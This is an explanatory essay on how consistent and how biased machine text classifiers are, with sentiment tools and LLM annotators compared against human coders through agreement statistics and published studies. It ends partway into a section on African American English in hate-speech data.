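# Bias and consistency in AI classifiers of text

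## Scoring text by machine and what is claimed for it

A text classifier is a program that labels a piece of text with a category, such as "negative" or "offensive", or a score, such as 62 out of 100. Retailers use classifiers to analyze customer reviews, social media companies use them to find hate speech, and examination boards use them to mark essays. Social scientists use them to sort speeches, news reports and tweets that are too numerous for any team to read.

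Sentiment analysis is the best-known branch of this work. The usual task is to decide whether a writer is positive or negative about something. Bing Liu (2010), in *Sentiment Analysis and Subjectivity*, introduces it with a short review of an iPhone. The buyer likes the touch screen and the voice quality, finds the battery life short, and reports that their mother thought the phone too expensive. A single label for the whole review loses most of this detail. Readers can also disagree about how to label each part. Liu counts the remark about the battery as negative, but the buyer adds that it "is ok for me", so another reader could reasonably call it neutral. Researchers therefore write a codebook, a set of rules for assigning labels to texts, though the rules never settle every case.

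### One review, four ways to label it

*What is Sentiment Analysis?*, an undated guide from Amazon's cloud-computing company, AWS, includes a shorter review that shows how the methods differ: "Yeah, great. It took three weeks for my order to arrive."

An annotator (a person who labels texts) will almost certainly call this negative, even if the codebook doesn't mention sarcasm. The annotator knows that three weeks is a long wait and has heard people say "great" in that tone before.

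A word-list program uses a table that gives each word a valence, a number for how positive or negative it is. In *VADER*, Hutto and Gilbert (2014) built such a table for social media. They collected over 9,000 words, emoticons and abbreviations and had ten paid online workers rate each one from −4 to +4, without any surrounding sentence. They kept the roughly 7,500 items whose average was not zero and whose ratings did not vary too much. "Okay" scored 0.9, "good" 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5. VADER also applies five rules for grammar and emphasis, but it mostly adds up valences, and the review contains "great" and nothing plainly negative to offset it. AWS gives "positive" as the likely result.

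A trained classifier learns from labelled texts. Training adjusts the program's internal weights until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible, and the program then applies the same weights to new texts. Its answer for the late parcel therefore depends on what it trained on. It could learn from thousands of complaints to online shops that "took three weeks" goes with a negative label, but it probably could not learn this from film reviews. AWS warns that a model trained on marketing data needs retraining before anyone uses it on social media.

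A language-model annotator is a large language model that labels texts from written instructions, with few or no labelled examples. Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the codebooks of published studies and had it redo 27 labelling tasks. They compared it with classifiers they trained on the human labels, starting from BERT, a smaller language model. GPT-4 had not been trained specifically on those tasks, but it had learned from people. According to Törnberg (2023), in *ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages*, the models behind ChatGPT are first trained to predict the next piece of text in a vast store of web pages and books. They are then trained on conversations that human trainers wrote, and finally adjusted towards the answers that human annotators ranked highest. Sarcastic complaints are plentiful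 on the web, so a current model would very likely label the review correctly.

All three kinds of program therefore use human judgement, in the form of ratings of single words, labels on whole texts, or ordinary writing and rankings of answers.

### Two claims that usually travel together

AWS tells businesses that sentiment tools let them "avoid personal bias associated with human reviewers" and get "consistent and objective results". In its example, a customer loves a processor's speed but complains that it overheats, and a marketer might pass over the complaint. IBM's *What is sentiment analysis?* also promises more objective results, and gives the example of a human reader who labels a mixed review negative before reaching the praise. Pangakis and Wolken are much warier of automation and insist on human checks, but they grant that language models do not tire or lose attention.

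Machine scoring is said to be more consistent than human scoring, in that it gives the same text the same label each time, and less biased, in that its labels do not systematically err in one direction. Either claim can be true without the other. Suppose a review deserves 60 out of 100, and two scorers each rate it four times.

| | Four scores for the same review | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer A | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50 |
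| Scorer B | 48, 71, 55, 66 | 60 |

Scorer A is perfectly consistent and always ten points too harsh. Scorer B is erratic and has no lean at all. The standard way to write this down splits each score into parts:

$$\text{score} = \text{correct score} + \text{systematic error} + \text{random error}$$

Random error varies from one rating to the next and shrinks when ratings are averaged. Systematic error, or bias, is in the same direction for a kind of text or a group of people, so averaging doesn't reduce it. Suppose scorer A misses by ten points in the same direction every time, while scorer B's errors are random and typically nine points. Averaging a hundred ratings would typically reduce B's error to less than one point but leave A's at ten.

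The difference between bias and inconsistency matters because most users of sentiment scores look at averages over thousands of texts. A company with fifty human reviewers has fifty sets of personal biases, which partly cancel out in the average. If it replaces them with one classifier, that classifier's bias affects every score. Pangakis and Wolken similarly note that errors in automated annotation are likely to be correlated across texts, and so to add up to a systematic bias. A gain in consistency can therefore come with an increase in bias.

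### Measuring consistency

"Consistent" can refer to two measurements. Repeatability is how often the same rater gives a text the same label again, and agreement is how often different raters give it the same label. The literature sometimes compares the two as if they were the same. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) measured human agreement by having two people label each tweet and comparing their labels. The figure they call ChatGPT's intercoder agreement compares two responses from the same model, so it measures repeatability. A person asked twice would also be expected to match their own earlier label more often than a stranger's.

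Repeatability is not automatic for language models either. Most have a setting called temperature, which controls how much chance enters the output. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, set it to zero or chose the least "thinking" that the provider allowed, and ran four models twice over messages that teachers had sent to an AI system. The models reproduced their own labels exactly on between 71.1% and 99.2% of messages. (The lower figure is less alarming than it looks, because each message could take any combination of 72 labels and one change broke the match.)

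Raw percentages have a further weakness, which is that raters agree some of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for two raters, is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of texts on which the raters agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each handed out labels at random while keeping to their own usual frequencies. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and negative values are possible. Suppose that raters A and B label 100 reviews:

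| | B: negative | B: not negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: negative | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| A: not negative | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

They agree on 40 + 45 = 85 reviews, so $p_o$ = 0.85. By chance, both would label a review "negative" with probability 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.225 and "not negative" with probability 0.50 × 0.55 = 0.275. These sum to $p_e$ = 0.50, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

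Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the disagreement observed within texts and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if labels were drawn at random from the pool of all raters' labels. Alpha can be used with any number of raters, with missing labels and with numerical scores, which explains its popularity in the social sciences. Analysts commonly require an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8. In the table above, $D_o$ is 0.15. The pool contains 95 "negative" labels and 105 others, so two labels drawn from it differ about half the time, and alpha is again 0.70.

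Both coefficients fall when a category is rare. If the raters still disagree on 15 reviews, but agree on only 3 that are negative and 82 that are not, raw agreement is still 85%. Chance agreement rises to 0.81, because two raters who nearly always say "not negative" will usually agree by chance, and both kappa and alpha drop to 0.21.

Annotators can agree on most texts and still have a low alpha when few labels are positive. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) each labelled the same 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, working separately from the same codebooks. In four of the studies, fewer than 14% of labels were positive, and the three agreed on more than 85% of texts while alpha stayed below 0.45. They agreed 90% of the time for texts about "commercial issues", with an alpha of 0.37, and 88% of the time for "fiscal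 policy", with an alpha of 0.73. By the formula for alpha, those figures imply a positive share of about 9% for the commercial texts and about a third for the fiscal ones.

The drop carries information, although some statisticians regard it as a defect of the coefficients. In the invented example with rare negatives, at least one rater called 18 reviews negative, and the two raters agreed on only 3 of those. The 3 out of 18 should matter more than the 85% overall agreement to anyone who wants to find negative reviews, or hate speech, which is rare in most collections of posts. The coefficients do not, however, support a quick comparison between two tasks whose categories differ in frequency. Liu and colleagues, who had 72 possible labels and about two per message, avoided the problem by using Jaccard similarity, the number of labels that two raters share divided by the number that either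 of them used. This measure gives no credit for labels that both left out.

None of these measures detects bias. Two raters who are both ten points too harsh on every review agree perfectly.

### Three things called bias

Like "consistency", "bias" is ambiguous. It can mean any of three faults in a classifier, and a test for one can miss the others.

A classifier may score the same content differently when the text mentions a different group. Researchers test for this with matched pairs of texts that differ in one detail. For example, "My Danish landlord fixed the boiler" and "My Nigerian landlord fixed the boiler" should get the same sentiment score. Sentiment systems have often failed such tests.

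A classifier may also make more mistakes on texts written by one group than by another. For example, a hate-speech classifier might wrongly flag 5% of harmless posts in the standard language and 15% of harmless posts in a dialect. Swapping "Danish" for "Nigerian" would not reveal this difference, because the errors come from how the classifier handles the dialect, and the posts need not mention any group.

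A classifier can also have a general lean, such as generosity in marking. Törnberg measured one by taking 500 tweets from US senators, half from each party, and asking raters to guess the author's party. An even-handed rater would answer "Democrat" about half the time. Every type of rater gave that answer too often. GPT-4 and two political scientists did so to a similar degree, and paid online workers did so significantly more. The harm from a lean depends on the use. An examiner who adds five points to every essay does not change the ranking of candidates but passes some who should fail. If one group has more essays just under the pass mark, the extra points also produce unequal error rates between groups, so a general lean and unequal error rates are not always separate faults in practice.

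On the sales pages, "personal bias" means one reader's own preferences, which doesn't exactly match any of these. A program might well remove those preferences while keeping a bias that most readers share.

### Human labels as the yardstick

Researchers measure a classifier's accuracy or bias by comparing its output with reference labels, which nearly always come from people. Pangakis and Wolken treat the human labels of the published studies as the truth because the labelling procedures had passed peer review, and they argue that nobody can measure a model's biases without such labels. This is a sensible way to catch a bad classifier, but it cannot support the claim that a classifier is less biased than the people who supplied the labels.

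To see why, suppose that human annotators score reviews in some dialect with an average error of $h$ points, and that a classifier scores them with an average error of $c$. Comparing the two yields only the difference, $c - h$. If the humans are 8 points too harsh, a classifier that has copied their harshness shows a difference of zero and looks flawless. A fairer classifier, only 3 points too harsh, shows a difference of 5 and looks too generous. The difference would also be 5 if the humans were exactly right and the classifier really were too generous, and the labels alone aren't enough to distinguish these cases. The classifier therefore gets the best result when its bias is identical to the humans'. Nakamura and colleagues add that when the machine and a person disagree about a text, either may be wrong, or the text and the codebook may allow both answers.

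Averaging human labels reduces the effect of individual raters' biases but doesn't remove a bias they all share. Hutto and Gilbert compared VADER with individual people, using the mean rating of 20 people as the reference for each tweet. VADER scored 0.96 and individuals 0.84 at sorting tweets into positive, neutral and negative, as measured by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and missed cases. The two were about level at rating the strength of the sentiment, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.89. So a word list can classify tweets better than a single reader. This is decent evidence for the claim about personal bias, because one rater's quirks count as errors against the mean of twenty. The comparison can't detect a bias that all twenty share, because the reference contains it too. VADER may also have that bias, since its word scores are themselves averages of human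 ratings.

Showing that a model is more accurate than human annotators requires evidence that doesn't come from the annotators. Törnberg could report that GPT-4 was more accurate than the human raters because a senator's party is a matter of record. There is no such record of whether a review is really negative or a joke really offensive. As a substitute, Liu and colleagues showed an education researcher pairs of label sets for the same message, without saying which came from a person and which from a model. The models' Jaccard similarity with the human coders averaged only 0.30, compared with 0.52 among the humans. Yet in the 515 human-model pairs where the researcher had a preference, the researcher chose the human labels 51.5% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The researcher sided with the models even on some labels where the coders agreed fairly well with one another.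 For example, when only one of the two sets contained the label "Entire Lesson Planning", the researcher endorsed it 56% of the time if a model had applied it and 32% if a person had, which suggests that the coders all tended to use it too sparingly. But the researcher was the only judge, and Liu and colleagues concede that another expert might have sided with the coders.

Matched pairs can reveal one kind of bias without a reference label. If two sentences differ only in a landlord's nationality, a gap between their scores is a fault, whatever the right score is. Researchers can also give the same pairs to human annotators and compare the gap in their scores with the gap in the classifier's.

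## Whether classifiers are more consistent than people

A claim that a classifier is consistent can rest on any of four tests. Researchers can run the same model twice on the same texts, either reword its instructions or switch to a newer version, give the same texts to several different models, or check whether a model agrees with a person as closely as a second person would. The first test is the easiest to pass, and a model that passes it can do badly on the others.

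Consistency also has to be weighed against bias, and a short equation shows where the balance lies.

### Trading bias against random error

If a score is the correct score plus a systematic error plus a random error, the average squared error has two parts:

$$\text{mean squared error} = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Here $b$ is the bias, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the random error (its typical size), and $n$ is the number of raters whose scores are averaged. Squaring the sum of the two errors also produces a cross term, but it averages to zero because the random error does.

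Suppose people who score reviews out of 100 are 1 point too harsh on average, with a random spread of 6 points, while a classifier is 4 points too harsh on average, with a spread of 1 point.

| Who scores the review | Squared bias | Random part | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 1 | 36 | 37 |
| The machine | 16 | 1 | 17 |
| Two people, averaged | 1 | 18 | 19 |
| Three people, averaged | 1 | 12 | 13 |

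The classifier has four times the bias of a person, but its total error is still much lower than one person's because it has almost no random error. Its error is slightly lower than that of two people averaged together, and higher than that of three. Running the classifier again can't reduce this error much, since it never falls below 16.

The ranking changes if the aim is an average over many reviews. Over 10,000 reviews the random errors almost cancel out, leaving one person's average wrong by about 1 point and the machine's by about 4. A person can therefore be the better choice for judging a product even when the machine is better at judging a single review.

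All this assumes that raters err independently. People who read the same sarcastic review may all miss the joke, and then their errors rise and fall together. If the random errors of any two raters have a correlation of $\rho$, the equation becomes

$$\text{mean squared error} = b^2 + \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

A correlation of only 0.2 between people's random errors raises the error of three averaged people from 13 to 17.8, slightly worse than the machine's. The random part of the error stays above 0.2 × 36 = 7.2 however many people the company adds. The value of extra raters, human or machine, depends heavily on this correlation.

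### One model, run twice

A trained classifier usually passes this test automatically. Its weights don't change once training ends, so the same text gets the same label every time.

Language models usually add an element of chance at the last step. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) set out the mechanism in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*. The model computes a number $z$ for every word or word fragment it could output next, and turns these numbers into probabilities:

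$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t/T}}{\sum_{s} e^{z_s/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. Suppose that $z$ is 0.4 higher for "negative" than for "neutral", and that no other label has a chance. At a temperature of 1, the model outputs "negative" 60% of the time, and two runs agree 52% of the time. At 0.2 it outputs "negative" 88% of the time and two runs agree 79% of the time. As the temperature approaches zero, the answer is always "negative" and repeatability is perfect, although the margin between the two labels is as thin as before.

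The best-known early measurements come from *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, in which Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli had the model then behind ChatGPT label 6,183 tweets and news articles by relevance, topic, stance and framing. It used the codebook they had written for their research assistants. Two runs gave the same label 91% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 97% at 0.2. Two trained assistants agreed on 79% of labels, and two crowd workers (people paid online by the task) on 56%.

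ChatGPT was also about 25 percentage points more accurate than the crowd workers. Gilardi and colleagues treated the assistants' labels as correct and counted only texts on which both assistants agreed, so the result is weak evidence about accuracy on texts that people find hard. ChatGPT's accuracy was also well below its repeatability. It correctly judged whether a text was relevant between 59% and 83% of the time, depending on the dataset.

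The fair way to compare a model's consistency with a person's is to have each label the same texts twice, but researchers seldom do this with people. Shvets (2026) did so in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*. An expert reader divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels for its role in the plot, such as "disruption" or "return". The reader did this three times for each myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Kappa between the reader's labels from different rounds was only 0.17 to 0.29, even though the reader had devised the labelling scheme. Models from the Claude, Gemini and Qwen families, each run ten times, scored 0.50 to 0.85.

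Shvets compares the reader's consistency with the models' only loosely, because there was a single reader, the task was unusually interpretive, and the models repeated it almost at once. Kappa also understates the reader's consistency. In two of the myths, the reader's second pass began the same plot function one step earlier or later than the first about twice as often as chance would produce, and kappa counts each shift as plain disagreement. Still, the result makes it hard to assume that a careful person would reproduce their own labels. Examiners face the same test when they mark the same essays twice.

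High repeatability has an awkward consequence for anyone who wants to average several runs, because two runs of one model are not two independent raters. Zhang and Martinez (2025) measured the problem in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*. They had seven models judge 250 answers to reasoning questions, deciding whether each matched a reference answer. Each model judged every answer ten times under each of three prompts, which made 52,500 judgments in all. They then calculated how strongly the ratings of one answer resembled each other, compared with ratings of different answers, and converted this correlation into an effective number of raters:

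$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

On the half-correct, half-incorrect portion of the test, the correlations ran from 0.50 to 0.93. Ten runs were therefore equivalent to between 1.81 and 1.07 independent ratings. More runs would barely help, since this equivalent number, $n_{\text{eff}}$, can't exceed $1/\rho$, which is two ratings at a correlation of 0.50.

Suppose a model misses the sarcasm of "Yeah, great" in the review of the late parcel and labels the review "positive" nine times in ten. Running it a hundred times would give a precise estimate of how often it outputs "positive", but would not help anyone find the right label. A second person might catch the tone because they have read different things, whereas another run uses the same weights and would usually repeat the mistake.

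Numerical tasks show the same pattern. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough numerical estimates, and the errors of two runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.906. Thirty runs were therefore equivalent to only 1.1 independent runs. At a correlation of 0.9, averaging ten runs of the machine in the earlier example would reduce its error from 17 to 16.91.

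Repeated runs can flag labels that are more likely to be wrong, but agreement between runs doesn't guarantee that a label is right. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation*, Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026) ran four models ten times on anthropologists' descriptions of rituals. When more than 90% of the runs agreed on a label, it was correct 81% of the time, compared with 68% when no more than half of them agreed.

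### New wording, new versions and new training data

Temperature zero makes a classifier's output repeatable, which hides thin margins between labels without widening them. In the example where "negative" led "neutral" by 0.4, suppose a researcher rewords the instructions without changing their meaning, and this lowers the lead by 0.5. "Neutral" is now ahead by 0.1. At temperature zero, the model outputs "negative" every time under the old wording and "neutral" every time under the new one.

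How often this happens varies widely between tasks. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) describes a fairly mild case, in which a model labelled job tasks by how exposed they are to automation. A second model rewrote the instructions three times, keeping every category, threshold and rule, and the first model relabelled 1,000 of the tasks with each version. Its basic label, exposed or not exposed, matched the original on 88.7%, 87.0% and 84.3% of them. Ordinary variation between runs may account for some of the mismatches. On a finer scale of exposure, the three rewordings produced labels within one step of each other on 99.8% of tasks, while each produced labels within one step of the original on 96% to 98%. The rewordings agreed more with each other than with the original, perhaps because a single model wrote all three in a similar style.

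Other results are much worse. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) compares prompts with the same meaning on two models and reports a spread of over 40% in agreement between pairs of prompts. Camuffo and colleagues found that the wording of a concept, the framing, the phrasing of a prompt and the choice of model could shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points in tasks typical of business strategy research. They designed these demonstrations to expose instability, so the upper figure is better read as a possible shift than a typical one. A researcher who can choose among prompts can also arrive at false findings, a risk that *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) aims to quantify.

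At the other extreme, *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) covers 9,961 survey sessions in which people both wrote comments and gave a rating. Four combinations of prompt and model predicted the rating from the comments, and in 93.5% of sessions all four predictions fell within one point of each other. A one-point tolerance is easier to meet than an exact match. The paper also suggests that the choice of prompt or model hardly matters when the text is clear, which could reconcile these figures.

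Nakamura and colleagues found independent support for this when they varied the instructions given to 13 models. Most of the models changed their labels significantly more often on texts that had also divided human coders, presumably because the models favor one label over another by a thinner margin on such texts. If so, a researcher can judge a prompt's stability only for a particular collection of texts. A prompt that is stable on plainly worded product reviews might not be stable on sarcastic ones.

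None of these experiments isolates a change of version, but a new version has different weights, so comparisons between different models are relevant. *LLMs outperform outsourced human coders on complex textual analysis* (Bermejo, Gago and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on extracting information from 210 Spanish news articles about local government finances. The more advanced models matched the experts' labels more often than the older ones did. If two versions score differently against the same expert labels, they must have labelled some articles differently, so a more accurate version is also inconsistent with the one it replaces. If a company switches to a better model in January and the average sentiment of its reviews rises, its customers may be no happier than in December. The company would have to run the new model on the old reviews to find out.

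Retraining has the same effect on a trained classifier. Goh, Cai and colleagues (2020) measured this effect in an older experiment, *Evaluating human versus machine learning performance in classifying research abstracts*. They used 2,523 summaries of projects funded by the European Research Council, each from one of 19 subject panels. Sixty-three undergraduates studied either 190 or 380 labelled summaries in the morning and sorted 247 new ones in the afternoon, with a bonus for correct answers. The researchers then trained support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, on the same sets of labelled summaries.

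The classifiers matched the real panels more often than the students did. They also agreed more with each other, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.515 between classifiers trained on different examples and 0.363 between students. The classifiers' figure may be too low, because the experimenters deliberately picked training sets that produced especially good and especially bad classifiers.

In a later round of the experiment, kappa was 0.913 among the classifiers and 0.405 among 26 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. Goh and colleagues say they expected near-perfect agreement among the classifiers because each had trained on all the summaries outside its own test set, so their training data overlapped almost completely. The classifiers were therefore close to being one rater counted many times, and the 0.515 is a better guide to how much classifiers trained separately by two organisations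 would agree.

### Different models on the same text

Moderation services can score the same text very differently. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, built more than 1.3 million English sentences from templates, combining 125 groups of people with hateful, neutral or positive phrases. They scored the sentences with seven systems: the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, Google's Perspective, and four general-purpose language models. They set the temperature to zero where possible. For the same hateful sentences about "woke people", the average score ranged from 0.417 with OpenAI's moderation service to 0.943 with Mistral's. For sentences about Christians, it ranged from 0.588 to 0.970.

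Some of the disagreement between classifiers comes from differences in scale. Fasching and Lelkes estimate that OpenAI's service flags a sentence when its score passes 0.40 and Mistral's when it passes 0.629, so only OpenAI's would flag a sentence that both scored at 0.5. But scale can't explain the scores for positive sentences. Friendly statements about "alt-right members" averaged 0.957 with Mistral's service, far above its cut-off, and 0.000 with GPT-4o. Fasching and Lelkes suggest that Mistral's service treats the mention of certain groups as a sign of hate speech in itself, while OpenAI's gives more weight to what the sentence says about them.

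They also call a system inconsistent when its scores vary widely across the hateful sentences. This is less convincing, because those sentences ranged from insults to explicit calls for harm. A wide spread, as with OpenAI's moderation service, may mean that the system separates mild cases from severe ones. Mistral's service had a very narrow spread because it scored nearly all of them close to the maximum.

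The systems date from 2024 and the sentences are artificial, so the exact figures won't describe current services. Fasching and Lelkes also gave the general-purpose models no definition of hate speech, because they wanted to see which definition each model would apply. People without a codebook would disagree too. But the cause makes little difference to a user whose post is removed from one platform and stays up on another.

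Several results suggest that combining the votes of models that disagree in this way brings only a limited gain, because their errors are not independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models label 1,000 items. The average correlation between the errors of two models was 0.391, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, less than one item would be expected to fool all nine. On the remaining 659 items, some models were right and some were wrong, so models can disagree often and still share many of their errors.

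A model counts as wrong here when its label differs from the reference label, so a mistaken reference label would make nine correct models look wrong together. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* reports a correlation of 0.591 between the errors of different models, and an audit that marked 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly faulty. Removing those items changed the models' average errors by only about 5%, so faulty reference answers were not the main reason that the models erred together.

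According to Bermejo and colleagues, Bojić and colleagues gave 100 short English texts to 33 trained annotators and seven language models. Agreement on sentiment was 0.95 within both groups. The models agreed more than the people did about political leaning (0.80 against 0.55) and emotional intensity (0.85 against 0.65). Agreement on sarcasm was only 0.25 in both groups. A hundred texts is a small sample, but the pattern fits the results on prompts, with high agreement on plain statements and low agreement where the intended meaning differs from the literal one.

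### Models against people

Whether models match people depends heavily on who the people are. In the Spanish news experiment, Bermejo and colleagues used university students as the human coders and paid them according to performance. All four models reproduced the experts' labels better than the students did, and did better on long, difficult articles than the students did on short, easy ones. The models' answers were also more consistent than the students'.

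In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues asked 24 language students whether sentences from TED talks expressed an emotion, a judgement of someone's behaviour or an appreciation of a thing. Even after a semester of training, the students didn't reach high agreement, while the best model's labels came fairly close to those of an experienced linguist, with an F1 of 0.77. However, none of the students was a native speaker of English, and the standard reflected the habits of a single linguist.

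Nakamura and colleagues tested whether a model could join a group of human coders without standing out, and they treated no one as the standard. They gave 13 models, dating from May 2024 to April 2026, the same codebooks and texts from 14 political science studies that the three researchers had used themselves. They then split the studies into the seven on which the three had agreed most and the seven on which they had agreed least.

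| Krippendorff's alpha | Person with person | Model with person (all but the oldest model) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven more reliable studies | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven less reliable studies | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

By this measure, most of the models were roughly interchangeable with the people. Agreement depended more on the task than on whether the rater was a person or a model. Alpha among the three people ranged from 0.87 for spotting negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric in parliamentary speeches, the task closest to sentiment analysis. On those speeches, two coders gave the same label 53% of the time, which is no better than chance.

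The models also had trouble with the same texts as the people. Nakamura and colleagues set one coder aside, sorted the texts by whether the other two agreed, and checked how often the models matched the coder set aside. They repeated this for each of the three coders. In the more reliable studies, the models matched the coder set aside on about 89% of texts where the other two agreed and 66% where they differed. In the less reliable studies, the figures were 81% and 65%.

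Models also disagreed with each other more often on texts where people disagreed. If a share $p$ of the models answers "yes", two models drawn at random, with repeats allowed, give different answers with probability $2p(1-p)$. In the more reliable studies, this probability averaged 0.075 on texts where all three people agreed and 0.250 where they split. In the other studies, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239. Much of what looks like model error may therefore be ambiguity in the text or the codebook.

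If unclear rules cause some of the disagreement, clearer rules should reduce it. In one study, three coders judged whether texts discussed an adversary's domestic politics, and their alpha was only about 0.27. The coders and models then labelled the texts again using a new codebook with sharper definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the coders rose to 0.64, and several models reached between 0.54 and 0.64 with them. Two of the smallest models got worse, perhaps because they couldn't handle the longer instructions.

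The people may instead have improved because they had seen the texts before and had written the new rules themselves. Neither explanation applies to the models or to the crowd workers, whom Nakamura and colleagues randomly assigned to one codebook or the other, and who also did better with the clearer one. The new codebook therefore probably had a real effect, though the size of the human gain is uncertain.

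Each of the 165 crowd workers labelled 20 texts from one study, ten on which the models agreed most and ten on which they agreed least. The workers also disagreed more on the texts that divided the models or the coders. But the models agreed with the three coders more than the workers did, on both reliable and unreliable tasks. This extends Gilardi and colleagues' earlier result to a comparison that doesn't treat anyone's labels as correct.

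The experiment's main weakness is its human coders. The three coders were the researchers themselves, doctoral students who knew what they were testing. They had no training in the tasks, no practice round and no discussion of hard cases, all of which coding teams normally have. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more, so the models matched a fairly low standard. In three of the studies, they could compare their labels with those of the original coders, and they disagreed with the original coders no more than with each other. This suggests they were competent, but it doesn't show how well a trained team would do.

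A second concern is that the researchers reconstructed the codebooks from the published articles with the help of GPT-5.5, one of the 13 models tested. Instructions drafted by a language model may suit language models. However, the main findings held up in three further studies that used their original, more detailed codebooks. The tasks were also limited to yes-or-no questions, with 100 texts each. For texts that stay ambiguous under any codebook, Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range of results.

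Goodall and colleagues found that models did much worse on the ritual descriptions. They tested seven models on 567 excerpts from the anthropological record, with a median length of 653 words. On six questions about synchronised behaviour, such as whether people danced or marched in unison, the average kappa was 0.57 among expert coders but only 0.23 among the models. On a larger set of 115 features, the best model achieved an F1 of 0.41 against an expert's labels.

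The two experiments conflict less than these numbers suggest. Goodall and colleagues included some very small models, which can lower the average agreement. One of them reported synchronised behaviour in almost every excerpt. They also gave the models short definitions without worked examples, and they acknowledge that fuller codebooks might have narrowed the gap. The models had more trouble with features on which people disagreed. But weak models and short definitions can't explain the whole gap. The experts had the same definitions and agreed far better, probably because they knew things about rituals that the excerpts didn't include. Several of the models were among the stronger ones of 2025, and they still did much worse than people on questions that people found fairly easy. It is not yet safe to assume that models match people on long texts that require specialist knowledge.

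In the ritual experiment, the experts and most of the models also erred in opposite directions, which agreement figures don't show. Compared with the labels they agreed on after discussion, the experts working alone missed synchronised behaviour 51% of the time and wrongly reported it only 4% of the time. Most of the models reported it too often. An anthropologist estimating how common this behaviour is would therefore get too low a figure from the experts working alone and too high a figure from most of the models.

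## How annotators' judgements pass into a classifier

Several annotators usually read each text, and researchers train the classifier on the label that most of them chose. They usually leave out the individual answers, so a post that three of five annotators called offensive gets the same training label as a post that all five called offensive.

### What voting does to errors

Voting works well on random slips. Suppose five people label a harmless post, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly calling it offensive, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if at least three of them are:

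$$P(\text{majority wrong}) = \sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,r^{k}(1-r)^{5-k}$$

where $r$ is the chance that one annotator is wrong. With $r$ = 0.2 the sum is 0.058, so the vote cuts the error from 20% to about 6%.

Now suppose the post is in a dialect that most of the annotators don't speak, and each has a 60% chance of mistaking a friendly phrase for an insult. The same formula gives a 68% chance that the majority label is wrong, and adding annotators raises that chance.

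| Chance that one annotator wrongly says "offensive" | Majority of 5 wrong | Majority of 25 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 0.04% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |
| 60% | 68% | 85% |

Majority voting makes an error less common if fewer than half of the annotators tend to make it, and more common if more than half do. It can also lower the error rates for two groups while widening the gap between them. If annotators wrongly flag 20% of harmless posts in the standard language and 40% in a dialect, voting lowers the rates to 6% and 32%. But the gap grows from 20 points to 26, and the dialect's rate goes from twice that of the standard language to more than five times.

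These figures assume that every post in a row of the table is equally likely to mislead an annotator. If 60% of the dialect posts contain a phrase that misleads every annotator, and the rest mislead nobody, the majority is wrong on 60% of them, however many people vote.

Training can exaggerate the tendency a second time. Most classifiers output a probability, and training usually penalises them by a quantity called cross-entropy. For a group of posts that the classifier can't tell apart, the average penalty is

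$$L = -\left[\,q\log p + (1-q)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

where $q$ is the share of those posts with the label "offensive" and $p$ is the probability that the classifier gives them. The penalty is smallest when $p = q$. If 68% of the harmless dialect posts have the label "offensive", the classifier therefore learns to give each of them a probability of 0.68. A platform that removes everything above 0.5 would remove all of them. A mistake that single annotators made 60% of the time has become a rule without exceptions.

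Real posts differ in many ways that a classifier can use, so the effect is seldom this complete. The same mechanism explains why a classifier can be more accurate than the people who labelled its training data. If only 6% of a group of similar posts have a wrong label, the classifier gives the whole group a low probability of that label and does not repeat the scattered mistakes.

### African American English in hate-speech data

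African American English is a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary, spoken by many Black Americans and some other people. People who don't speak it can easily misjudge its tone. In late 2018, Google's Perspective classifier rated "I saw him yesterday" 6% toxic and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95% toxic, although speakers of the dialect understand both as harmless.

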